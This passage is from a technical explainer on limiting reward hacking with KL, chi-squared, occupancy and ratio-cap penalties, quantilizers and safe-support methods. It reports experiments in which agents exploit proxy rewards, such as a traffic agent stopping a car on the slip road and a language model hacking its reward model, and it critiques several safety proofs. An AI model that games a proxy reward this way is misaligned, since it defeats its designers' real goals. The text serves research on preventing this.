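3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², where χ² compares the new occupancy measure with the reference one.

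Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where each gain is the change in average reward, in standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by more than 0.44 standard deviations is certain to have raised the true reward too. The designer never has to observe the true reward, but she does need to know r. For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error of 10% of the true reward's variance, measured on the reference policy's behaviour, implies a correlation of at least 0.9.

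The bound can be too conservative to be useful. A policy can raise the proxy by at most √χ² standard deviations, so at χ² = 1 the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.63 standard deviations for r = 0.9, or 0.27 for r = 0.5. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the lower bound positive. A designer who relied on the bound in that environment would keep the reference policy and miss the improvement.

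Both rewards must have finite standard deviations under the reference policy. Many heavy-tailed rewards meet this condition. A KL penalty, by contrast, fails for heavy-tailed rewards even when it compares occupancy measures.

### What chi-squared implies for a bad event

Like KL, χ² can only fall when we merge outcomes. If we merge everything into "bad event" and "no bad event", with probabilities q under the reference and p under the new policy, what remains is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). This can't exceed the full χ², so

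p ≤ q + √( χ² · q(1 − q) )

If q is one in a million and χ² is 1, the limit is 0.1%. By Jensen's inequality, the KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), so a limit on χ² also limits the KL. A limit on the KL alone gives a far weaker guarantee.

| χ² | Limit on p from χ² | Largest possible KL (nats) | Limit on p from that KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.69 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.6 | 38% |
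| 10,000 | 10% | 9.2 | 71% |

Making the event rarer under the reference policy also lowers its maximum probability under the new policy more with χ² than with KL. If the reference probability is one in a billion and χ² = 1, the maximum falls to 0.003%. But a designer who can accept only a tenfold increase in the probability of a one-in-a-million event still has to keep χ² below 0.00008.

The bound also shows that a proxy can correlate highly with the true reward and still miss a rare disaster. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly, except that it ignores a one-in-a-million event that lowers the true reward by 100 standard deviations. The event adds only 1% to the variance, so r is still 0.995. At χ² = 1, the theorem allows the average true reward to fall by 0.1 standard deviations, which equals the expected loss from a 0.1% chance of the event.

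With occupancy measures, p and q are shares of time, which can be far smaller than the probability that an event happens in an episode. Suppose a disaster lasts one step out of 1,000 and happens once in a million episodes under the reference. Its share of time is then one in a billion, and with an occupancy χ² of 1 it can happen in up to 3.2% of episodes. The designer could compare whole trajectories instead, but χ² grows very quickly with length because 1 + χ² multiplies across steps, whereas KL adds. A χ² of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives about 21,000 for the trajectory.

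### Why a fixed action penalty cannot give this guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* proves that no fixed penalty on the average divergence between action distributions guarantees that raising the penalised proxy also raises the true reward. The result covers KL, TV, χ² and every other f-divergence, and it holds when the penalty is any increasing function of the average divergence.

The proof uses an environment in which every reward is +1 or −1. For r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the reference policy spends three quarters of its time in states where the true and proxy rewards agree. It splits the rest equally between state A, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and state B, where the signs are reversed. In A, the reference policy moves to B with probability 1% per step, and no action leads from B back to A. A new policy moves from A to B with probability 2% per step.

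The average action KL between these policies is 0.0003 nats. The new policy spends 16.7% of its time in B, up from 12.5%, so the average proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by 0.083. A KL penalty would outweigh the proxy gain only if β were above about 250. The occupancy term √((1 − r²) · χ²) is 0.14, which is larger than the proxy gain, so the change lowers an objective that subtracts this term.

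As γ approaches 1, the action KL in this construction tends to zero while the loss of true reward does not, so any β fixed in advance eventually fails. A designer who knows γ can divide the average KL by 1 − γ to recover the total. This restores a guarantee, but it also restores the large penalty on harmless changes.

### Estimating the divergence

Unlike the action KL, the occupancy divergence is hard to compute, because nobody has a formula for how often a complicated policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell which of the two policies produced a given state-action pair. If training finds the best possible discriminator, its output d equals the logarithm of the ratio of the new occupancy to the reference occupancy.

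Their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), repeats four steps:

1. Run both policies and collect equal numbers of trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator on them.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's samples.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1) from the proxy reward of each step, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and update the policy with PPO.

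For an occupancy KL penalty, the program subtracts λ · d instead. In the glucose environment described below, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log-ratio.

Because e^d can become very large, the program clips the penalty on each step and discards the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors. These precautions also weaken the link to the theorem. If a policy spends 0.5% of its time in a state that the reference occupies one millionth of the time, that state alone adds about 25 to χ², but the trimmed estimate can leave it out. The discriminator also cannot learn about a rare state that appears in neither batch.

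### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four simulated environments and on a language model. In each case, training on the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking.

- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward favours short journeys. The agent learns to stop a car on the slip road, so that traffic on the motorway speeds past while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
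- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects risks to health, and the proxy reflects the cost of treatment.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters tomatoes in a small grid. At the sprinkler it perceives every tomato as watered, so it can earn proxy reward by going there instead of watering them.

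The reference policies for the first three imitate existing controllers, driver models or lockdown strategies. For the tomatoes, the reference policy is a trained policy with 10% random actions. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands, and higher is better. Each penalty is shown at the best strength tested. The rows without a penalty come from the paper's first version.

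| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −48.9 | −10.24 | 7.62 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −47.5 | −10.68 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

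In the glucose and pandemic environments, action penalties prevented reward hacking only by keeping the agent about as good as the reference policy. Occupancy penalties allowed a real improvement over the reference policy, most of all in the glucose environment. In the traffic environment, the two kinds of penalty did almost equally well. Except in the tomato environment, the choice between KL and χ² mattered less than whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancies.

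The experimenters found the best penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which an ordinary designer can't do, and a wrong choice can give much worse results. In traffic, an occupancy KL penalty on state-action pairs scored −1.25 at its best strength and −53 at half that strength. The first version of the paper suggests choosing the strength at which the measured divergence falls most sharply. With occupancy KL, this rule beat the reference policy in three environments, but for glucose it scored −159 or −182, depending on whether the penalty included actions, and both scores are more than twice as bad as the reference. With action KL, the rule did worse than the reference in all four environments.

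Occupancy KL also detects reward hacking better than action KL does. Laidlaw and colleagues divided their training runs into segments and checked whether the agent was reward hacking in each. The probability that a segment with reward hacking had a larger divergence than one without was 94% to 100% for occupancy KL and 79% to 98% for action KL. They also tried stopping training when true reward was highest, which is the best early stopping can do. This beat the occupancy penalties only in the pandemic environment, so in these experiments, unlike in most of Gao and colleagues', the penalties did more than end training early.

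Action and occupancy divergence coincide for the language model, so the experiment compared only two penalties, KL and χ². A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. With the weakest penalties, the true reward was about 9. The best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94 and the best KL penalty to 16.81. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Over five runs, the χ² models won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL models won between 11.9% and 53.8%, a wider range because one of the five had learned to hack the reward. The median win rates differed by just over one percentage point, so the χ² penalty was mainly more reliable.

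That comparison doesn't test χ² against a correctly implemented KL penalty. The program added the KL penalty to the loss as ρ − 1 − ln ρ, which, as in the original GRPO, penalises KL(reference‖new) instead of KL(new‖reference). The gradient of its χ² penalty equals the gradient of that KL penalty plus half the gradient of χ². The experiment therefore supports adding a χ² term.

Staying close to a reference policy is worth less when the reference performs badly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address that case in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, using the same family of benchmarks. They train a policy on the proxy reward, ask people to compare its trajectories with those of the reference, learn a correction to the proxy from their answers, and repeat. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. The reference is used for comparison,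 so it needn't perform well. They report that the method matched or beat every alternative they tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Its safety depends on people seeing and recognising the bad behaviour, which is difficult for a one-in-a-million event.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method for training a language model directly on human comparisons, uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. It treats β · ln z as an answer's reward, where z is the answer's probability ratio, and adjusts the model until differences between these rewards predict people's choices.

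Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of this method by replacing ln z with z + ln z. The new formula corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the χ² divergence. They call the result χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO.

The change limits the ratios much more tightly. Ratios average 1 over the reference model's answers, so at least one answer has a ratio of 1 or less, and for that answer z + ln z is at most 1. If the rewards span a range R, then z + ln z is at most 1 + R/β for every other answer, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. The corresponding limit under a KL penalty is e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two limits are 21 and 485 million. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million failure with a mistaken reward of 1, the KL optimum at this β gives bad answers 99.8% of the time, while the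 χPO optimum gives them 18 times in a million.

At the same β, however, χPO also raises the probability of good answers much more slowly. A fairer comparison chooses β separately for each penalty so that both achieve the same benefit. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a failure that occurs once in a million attempts mistakenly earns 2. We choose each β so that, without the failure, the optimal policy would solve the problem half the time. With it, the KL-optimal policy produces the failure in a third of its answers and the χPO-optimal policy in one in a thousand. If the failure earned only 1, like a correct solution, the two policies would do equally well, because under either penalty the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

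Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for learning from limited data. With n comparisons, the model's average true reward falls short of that of any chosen policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 plus that policy's χ²-divergence from the reference. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when the data cover a good policy well.

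Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible actions, described here for a dataset of 1,000 comparisons. The reference takes a decent action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions once in 2,000 choices. One rare action is worth 1, while the other and the remaining action are worth 0. In about 14% of datasets neither rare action appears, so the data don't show which of them is valuable and the learner may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.072, DPO then takes the worthless rare action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.25. χPO takes it 0.4% of the time and averages 0.49. Doubling β would raise DPO's average to 0.47, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate example in which DPO does poorly at every value of β.

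The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that people's choices follow the odds rule described earlier for reward models. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose the ideal β from data. The theorem concerns average reward, so the cap on the ratio is more useful for a rare failure. That cap holds at the exact optimum even when the learned reward is wrong.

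### Where the KL falls within a reply

Two models can have the same trajectory KL from a reference model but differ from it at different points in a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the per-token KL between models with safety training and their counterparts without it. Most of the KL was in the first few tokens of the reply.

As in the cliff example, a few changed actions can lead to entirely different states. Suppose a base model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, the safety-trained model does so 99% of the time, and both continue any given opening in the same way. The KL is 2.9 nats at the opening and zero afterwards. The average over 200 tokens is only 0.015 nats, although nearly every reply is now different from beginning to end.

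Some later methods are meant to spread the change over the whole reply. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) revises each reply in repeated steps, and the KL from the initial version rose at the first, middle and last positions. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a reasoning model and averages the KL from its base model at each token position. This average stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

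Both papers interpret sustained KL on safety prompts as a sign of deeper safety training. It shows that the token distributions later in the reply have changed, but a model that had learned to give longer harmful answers could have the same profile. The average KLs at each position add up to the trajectory KL only if the replies are sampled from the newly trained model. On replies from any other source, the averages can miss openings that the new model prefers and the base model almost never used.

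## Capping probability ratios or staying within a safe policy's support

χPO limits probability ratios only indirectly, through a penalty. A designer can also cap the ratio itself, or forbid every action that a safe policy never takes. Both rules apply to each outcome separately, so a huge increase in one rare outcome can't disappear into an average.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. It ranks the reference policy's actions, which can be whole plans or answers, by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction f, keeping their relative odds. If the reference policy describes how likely a person is to take each action, the quantilizer is a compromise between a human and a maximiser, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,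 where Taylor worked.

Let S be the set of best actions, with total probability f under the reference policy π₀. The quantilizer takes each action in S with probability π₀(a)/f and never takes any other. For any set of actions B, its probability is therefore

π₀(B and S) / f ≤ π₀(B) / f

so no event becomes more than 1/f times as likely. If each action has an expected cost c(a) that is never negative, then

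E_quantilizer[c] = Σ_{a in S} π₀(a) · c(a) / f ≤ E_reference[c] / f

because leaving out the actions outside S can only lower the sum. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that this trade-off is the best possible, and *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. No policy with the same cap earns a higher proxy reward, because the quantilizer gives the best actions all the probability that the cap allows. A policy that exceeds the cap for some action has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden cost might come from that action.

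The guarantee covers hidden harm but not the loss of hidden benefits. For example, if 90% of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the 10% with the highest proxy reward have a hidden harm of 9, the reference has an average hidden value of zero and a 0.1-quantilizer has an average of −9. Carey shows that if hidden harm is bounded but hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them. If neither is bounded, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

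### Comparison with a KL budget

A quantilizer's KL from the reference is ln(1/f), so when f = 0.37, the cap on the probability ratio is 2.7 and the KL is 1 nat. The table compares this cap with a KL budget of 1 nat, for an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference.

| Fraction kept | Cap on the ratio | KL (nats) | Limit on the event from the cap | Limit from that KL alone |
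|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
| 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 in a million | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 100 in a million | 38% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 55% |

For a language model, a developer can draw 1,000 answers from the reference model and return one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy reward. The cap of 10 then holds exactly. If the reference model gives bad answers at rate q, the 1,000 answers contain 1,000q bad ones on average. Each has at most a one-in-100 chance of being returned, so the failure rate is at most 10q. Best-of-10 sampling has the same cap, but its answers have lower proxy reward, ranking on average at the 91st percentile of the reference model's answers, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer.

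Any rule that returns one of n samples keeps the probability ratio at or below n, so a developer can try to improve the rule without losing the cap. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-n sampling, using a technique derived from a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-n, but only in a deliberately simplified model that is not meant to describe language or reward models realistically.

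### Choosing the fraction and the reference

A smaller f raises the proxy reward and weakens the guarantee. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the designer needs an f of at most 0.001 to make it succeed every time. A failure that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference can then occur in up to 0.1% of answers. In general, if good outcomes have probability g under the reference and bad ones have probability q, making the good ones certain allows a failure rate of up to q/g. Quantilization therefore works well when success is much more common than disaster, but it can't safely produce a success that is as rare as the disaster.

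*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that shrinking the fraction of top-scoring reference actions a quantilizer samples from appears to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. For example, suppose 1% of the reference's actions exploit an error in the proxy and score higher than all the others. These make up 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's actions and all of a 0.01-quantilizer's, and the proxy reward keeps rising as the fraction shrinks.

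*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. An ordinary agent may settle in one of these corrupt states because the observed reward is highest there. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If 1% of those states are corrupt, its guaranteed reward falls by only 1%. But if corrupt states have far higher observed rewards than ordinary ones, as they might for an agent that tampers with its own reward, a high threshold leaves only corrupt states to choose from.

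The reference policy also has to be safe. If it gives dangerous advice in 5% of answers, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so in half of them. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from, and the usual answer is to learn one by imitation. A cap on the probability ratio amplifies the imitation's errors much less than a KL budget does. For the imitated mountain guide, a budget of 1 nat let the share of rim steps rise from 0.5% to 30%, but a cap of 2.7 allows only 1.4%.

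Caps on probability ratios can also be multiplied together, unlike KL divergences. If the imitator never exceeds the trusted policy's probabilities by more than a factor of M, a quantilizer built on it never exceeds them by more than a factor of M/f. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any such M, whereas pessimistic imitation aims for M = 1.

Another worry is that an agent might hand its task to a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a target. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The cap limits the probability of building a successor, but not what the successor does afterwards. The cap therefore helps if the people in the data would almost never build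 a maximiser, but not if they commonly do.

### Repeated decisions

The cap applies to a single choice, so the caps multiply when an agent quantilizes every choice. With f = 0.5, twenty choices can make an event about a million times as likely. Keeping the cap at 10 for a 1,000-token answer would require each token's ratio to stay below 1.0023, which would allow almost no change.

In the cliff walk, quantilizing single steps is riskier than quantilizing whole plans. Suppose the proxy rewards steps on the rim, which the reference agent takes 10% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks single steps always steps on the rim and falls in 48.8% of walks. One that ranks complete three-step plans falls in 24.6% of walks, because most of the plans it keeps have only one rim step. The reference agent falls in 5.9%.

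Ranking complete plans is much harder when an agent has to react to what happens. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* considers the case where the hidden cost is a penalty added to the reward at each step. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. When costs add up over steps, capping the ratio of occupancy measures is enough to cap the expected cost, even if the ratio for the whole trajectory is much larger. This cap doesn't help with harm that comes from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone.

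### Carey's tests

Carey tested quantilization on three tasks with a faulty proxy reward, using recorded human play as the reference. Carey built the quantilizers by training a network to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy reward.

- **Mountain Car.** A car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards its position to the right. An agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill.
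- **Hopper.** A simulated robot should hop forwards, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards at the ankle. The trained agent leaned forwards and fell over.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game score, and the true reward penalises a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the agents trained on the proxy in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with f = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings, and those with larger fractions did about as well as imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward is never positive there.

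One likely reason is that there were only 380 recorded games of Video Pinball, so the best 1% is about four games. A network that imitates a handful of recordings also doesn't satisfy the cap exactly, because it can make mistakes that no player in the data made. The experiments therefore test imitation of filtered demonstrations, and are weak evidence about how well an exact quantilizer would do.

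### When zero probability stays zero

KL(new‖reference) is infinite for any policy that gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under the reference, so every finite KL budget rules out such events, whether it is 0.001 nats or 1,000. A KL penalty also rules them out, whatever the reward, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, which leaves zero probabilities at zero.

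This guarantee also holds over repeated updates. If each policy stays within the support of the one before, the last stays within the support of the first, however large the KL divergence between them becomes. A finite KL(reference‖new) does not keep the new policy within the reference's support.

Staying within the reference policy's support rules out an event only if the event is impossible under that policy, even if it has never been observed. Suppose a safe walker starts 20 paces from an edge on its left and takes 20 steps, each left or right at random. It goes left every time in about one walk in a million, so testers may never see it fall. Yet a policy that always steps left stays within the walker's support and goes over the edge every time. To rely on support, the designer has to show that every sequence of permitted actions is safe.

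### Policies that never give zero

Most neural-network policies choose among actions with a *softmax*, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the score the network gives it. That probability is never exactly zero, so the policy's support contains every available action, and requiring a finite KL rules out none of them. The same is true of Gaussian policies, because their density is positive everywhere.

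Suppose a softmax reference policy scores a rim step 20 below an inner step, which gives the rim step a probability of about two in a billion. With β = 0.05, a mistaken reward of 1 for the rim step multiplies its odds by e²⁰ and makes the two steps equally likely. If the reference probability were exactly zero, no reward could make the trained policy take the rim step.

The remedy is to give unsafe actions zero probability, for instance by setting their scores to minus infinity before applying the softmax. Both the new policy and the reference need this mask, or the KL becomes infinite and training fails. The mask on the new policy guarantees safety by itself, and the KL term only affects how the agent chooses among the remaining actions.

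Masking requires knowing which actions are unsafe in each state. Removing every action below some small probability is easier, but it also removes useful rare actions and doesn't prevent disasters made up of common ones. The second problem is serious for language models, because a dangerous answer can consist entirely of ordinary words.

### Safe-Support Q-learning

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses support to avoid unsafe states during training, when an agent would otherwise learn which states are unsafe by visiting them. A *behaviour policy*, π_b, collects all the data and is assumed never to leave a safe set of states. It needn't perform well, but it has to be random enough to explore the safe set. The designer can build it from hand-written rules or an existing controller, or fit it to a dataset of safe behaviour.

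The method first learns a *Q-value* for each state and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking that action and then acting well. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. That is risky here because the data never contain an unsafe action, so nothing corrects an overestimate of its value. Lim and colleagues replace the target with

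y = r + γ · max_π { Σₐ π(a|s′) · Q(s′, a) − λ · KL( π(·|s′) ‖ π̃_b(·|s′) ) }

where s′ is the next state and λ plays the part of β. By the same algebra as for language models, the best policy is proportional to π̃_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ). They prove that the equation has exactly one solution. A separate stage then extracts the policy from the finished Q-values.

The tilde in π̃_b marks a change that undoes the support guarantee. To keep the KL finite, Lim and colleagues mix the behaviour policy with a small share η of uniformly random choice:

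π̃_b(a|s) = (1 − η) · π_b(a|s) + η / (number of actions)

They point out that this doesn't affect safety during data collection, because the agent follows π_b itself at that stage. But the final policy is built from π̃_b, which gives every action a nonzero probability. With η = 0.01 and four actions, a forbidden action has a probability of 0.25% before the Q-values are taken into account.

The outcome then depends on the Q-values of untried actions, which stay at zero in a table initialized to zero. If the only reward is +1 for reaching a goal, zero is the lowest possible value, so the policy avoids untried actions. If instead each step has a negative reward and the safe actions are worth −1, the policy favors untried actions. With λ = 0.1, the final policy would take the forbidden action 98% of the time. Extracting the policy with the unsmoothed π_b would prevent this.

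The safe set is also an assumption. Lim and colleagues call it primarily conceptual and acknowledge that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states. A behaviour policy fitted to safe data may leave the safe set when it runs, so they use the version with a fitted policy only for learning from a fixed dataset.

They tested the method on two small tasks with five random seeds each, and report the results as curves. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, and the hand-written behaviour policy gives zero probability to actions that lead into a hole. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning improved on the behaviour policy, but the new method learned faster and more consistently. The Q-values of unsafe actions stayed at zero, which is harmless here because the only reward is +1 at the goal.

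In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues count a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With two discrete actions, the method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most established methods failed to learn or were unstable. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy fitted to data, the method was too cautious and earned low returns.

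Among policies with similar returns, the new method usually had fewer episodes with an unsafe tilt than the alternatives. This is evidence of safer behaviour on average, but some unsafe episodes still occurred, so the method did not achieve the total exclusion expected from the support argument.

### A student with a safe guide

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, let the learning agent act during training, with a safe policy ready to take over. They first train a *guide* in a simulator, where accidents do no harm, to explore widely while keeping its expected cost below a limit. This training uses no information about the later task. A *student* then learns the real task. Its reward includes a KL term that pulls it towards the guide, and the weight of this term grows when the student's expected cost is too high.

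A policy counts as safe here if its average cost per episode stays within a limit, so some violations are allowed. In three simulated navigation tasks, each unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and the limits were 5, 8 and 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues prove, for the guide but not the student, that a policy that is safe in the simulator remains safe in the real task if the simulator reproduces the costs correctly and its limit is no looser than the real task's.

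In the most successful version, the student starts each episode and the guide takes control after the first unsafe interaction. Over ten random seeds, this version stayed within the limits throughout training in all three tasks. CPO exceeded the limits early in training, even in the easier tasks, and starting it from a pre-trained safe policy did not fix this. The only other method that stayed safe throughout had an expert policy for the target task itself.

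Yang and colleagues also varied each part of their method separately in the simplest task. Whether the weight on the KL term was fixed, shrinking or adaptive made no difference to safety, although the student learned faster with the adaptive weight. When the student collected all the data, it broke the cost limit early in training despite the KL term. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student didn't learn a safe and effective policy. Safety during training therefore came mainly from handing control to the guide.

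The guide takes control only after a violation, which is acceptable when an episode may include several minor ones. On the cliff path, the agent would already have fallen by then.

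## Maximising divergence from an unsafe policy

AdvEx-RL also hands control to a safe policy when there is danger, but it is meant to do so before a violation. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) train a policy to be as far as possible in KL divergence from one that deliberately causes accidents. KL divergence usually serves to keep an agent close to a trusted policy.

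Maximising divergence from an unsafe policy is attractive because a designer often has no safe policy to use as a reference. An unsafe one is easier to get, since a program can learn to crash by trial and error in a simulator. But a large trajectory KL does not by itself imply fewer crashes, so the method needs a further argument to show that it improves safety.

### How AdvEx-RL works

AdvEx-RL trains three policies:

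1. The *adversary* learns to cause violations, such as collisions. Its reward is the cost that the environment charges for them, plus a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how varied its choices are. The bonus encourages it to explore different ways of doing harm.
2. The *safety policy* learns to maximise its trajectory KL from the adversary, KL(safety‖adversary).
3. The *task policy* learns the actual task, such as reaching a goal.

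Training the adversary also produces a *critic*, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the adversary's policy. When the finished agent runs, the task policy proposes each action. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds a threshold, a *shield* replaces the action with one from the safety policy. Rahman and colleagues choose the threshold separately for each environment.

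The critic's output roughly indicates how close the agent is to a collision. Suppose a collision has a value of 1, γ is 0.99, and there is no entropy bonus. If the adversary needs n steps to force a collision, Q is 0.99ⁿ, so a threshold of 0.8 triggers the shield when the adversary can force a collision within about 22 steps.

An exact critic would guarantee a limit on expected cost, because the adversary is the most harmful policy possible and no other policy could have a higher expected cost after the same action. But the guarantee is weak at this threshold, since it allows an expected discounted cost of 0.8. It also doesn't involve the KL divergence.

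### The theorem and its proof

The case for the KL term rests on a theorem by Rahman and colleagues. They claim that increasing the KL divergence between any policy and the adversary reduces the probability of a trajectory that violates safety, assuming that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. None of the five main steps in their proof supports this conclusion.

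1. The proof writes a policy's expected cost as an average of (ρ_adv/ρ_new) · ln(ρ_new/ρ_adv), where ρ is a policy's distribution over states and actions. In imitation learning, a designer can choose this formula as an artificial reward that makes an agent copy an expert. But the environment sets the cost of a collision, and that cost does not depend on how often either policy collides.
2. The proof then equates this average with −KL(new‖adversary). Multiplying out the formula gives −KL(adversary‖new), the other direction. Neither can be proportional to the expected cost, because costs are never negative and −KL is never positive.
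3. The next step uses an inequality from probabilistic inference. In its standard form, it shows that a policy's expected cost is at most a constant plus KL(new‖adversary). A larger KL therefore raises the upper limit on the cost.
4. A policy identical to the adversary has a high cost, and the proof infers that a policy far from it has a low one. This doesn't follow, because a policy can differ from the adversary by doing harm in another way.
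5. Finally, the proof moves from trajectories to states. It correctly notes that the trajectory KL is at least as large as the state KL. But this means that a policy can have a large trajectory KL from the adversary and still visit the same states.

Rahman and colleagues also state that Pinsker's inequality bounds the KL from above by the square root of TV, when it bounds TV in terms of the KL. An upper bound on the KL in terms of TV would mean that a policy with a large KL must have a large TV, but such a bound requires an extra assumption, as in the reverse Pinsker inequalities.

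### Two ways to crash

Suppose a car has one decision to make. It can swerve to safety or crash in one of two ways, A or B. The adversary chooses crash A 98% of the time and swerves 2% of the time. It has hardly ever tried crash B, so it chooses B with probability e^(−500).

| Policy | Crashes | KL from the adversary (nats) | TV from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the adversary | 98% | 0 | 0 |
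| Always swerve | 0% | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Crash A 95%, crash B 5% | 100% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
| Always crash B | 100% | 500 | 1.00 |

The policy with the highest KL always crashes. The mixture behaves almost exactly like the adversary and crashes slightly more often, yet its KL is over six times that of the safe policy.

Choosing another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance from the adversary is also slightly larger for a policy that always chooses crash B than for one that always swerves. The reverse divergence, KL(adversary‖new), is infinite for a policy that always chooses crash A, only because that policy never swerves and the adversary occasionally does.

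The theorem also fails without the adversary's 2% of swerves. An adversary that always chooses crash A is optimal, since no policy can crash more often. Always swerving has infinite KL from this adversary, but so does any policy that chooses crash B, even once in a million times.

Probabilities as small as e^(−500) are normal for continuous actions. A bell curve's density falls to that fraction of its peak at just under 32 standard deviations from the centre. Maximising divergence can easily go wrong, as with a car in a corridor. Suppose the adversary's policy is a single bell curve, which can't cover both walls without also covering the space between them, so it steers into the left wall. If the safety policy is a bell curve of the same fixed width, its KL from the adversary grows with the square of the distance between their centres. Steering into the right wall is twice as far from the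 adversary's choice as driving down the middle, so it scores four times as high.

### When a large KL does imply safety

A large KL does imply safety if the adversary gives equally harmful actions equal probabilities. With an entropy bonus of α per nat, the ideal adversary does exactly this. Its policy is

π_adv(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α )

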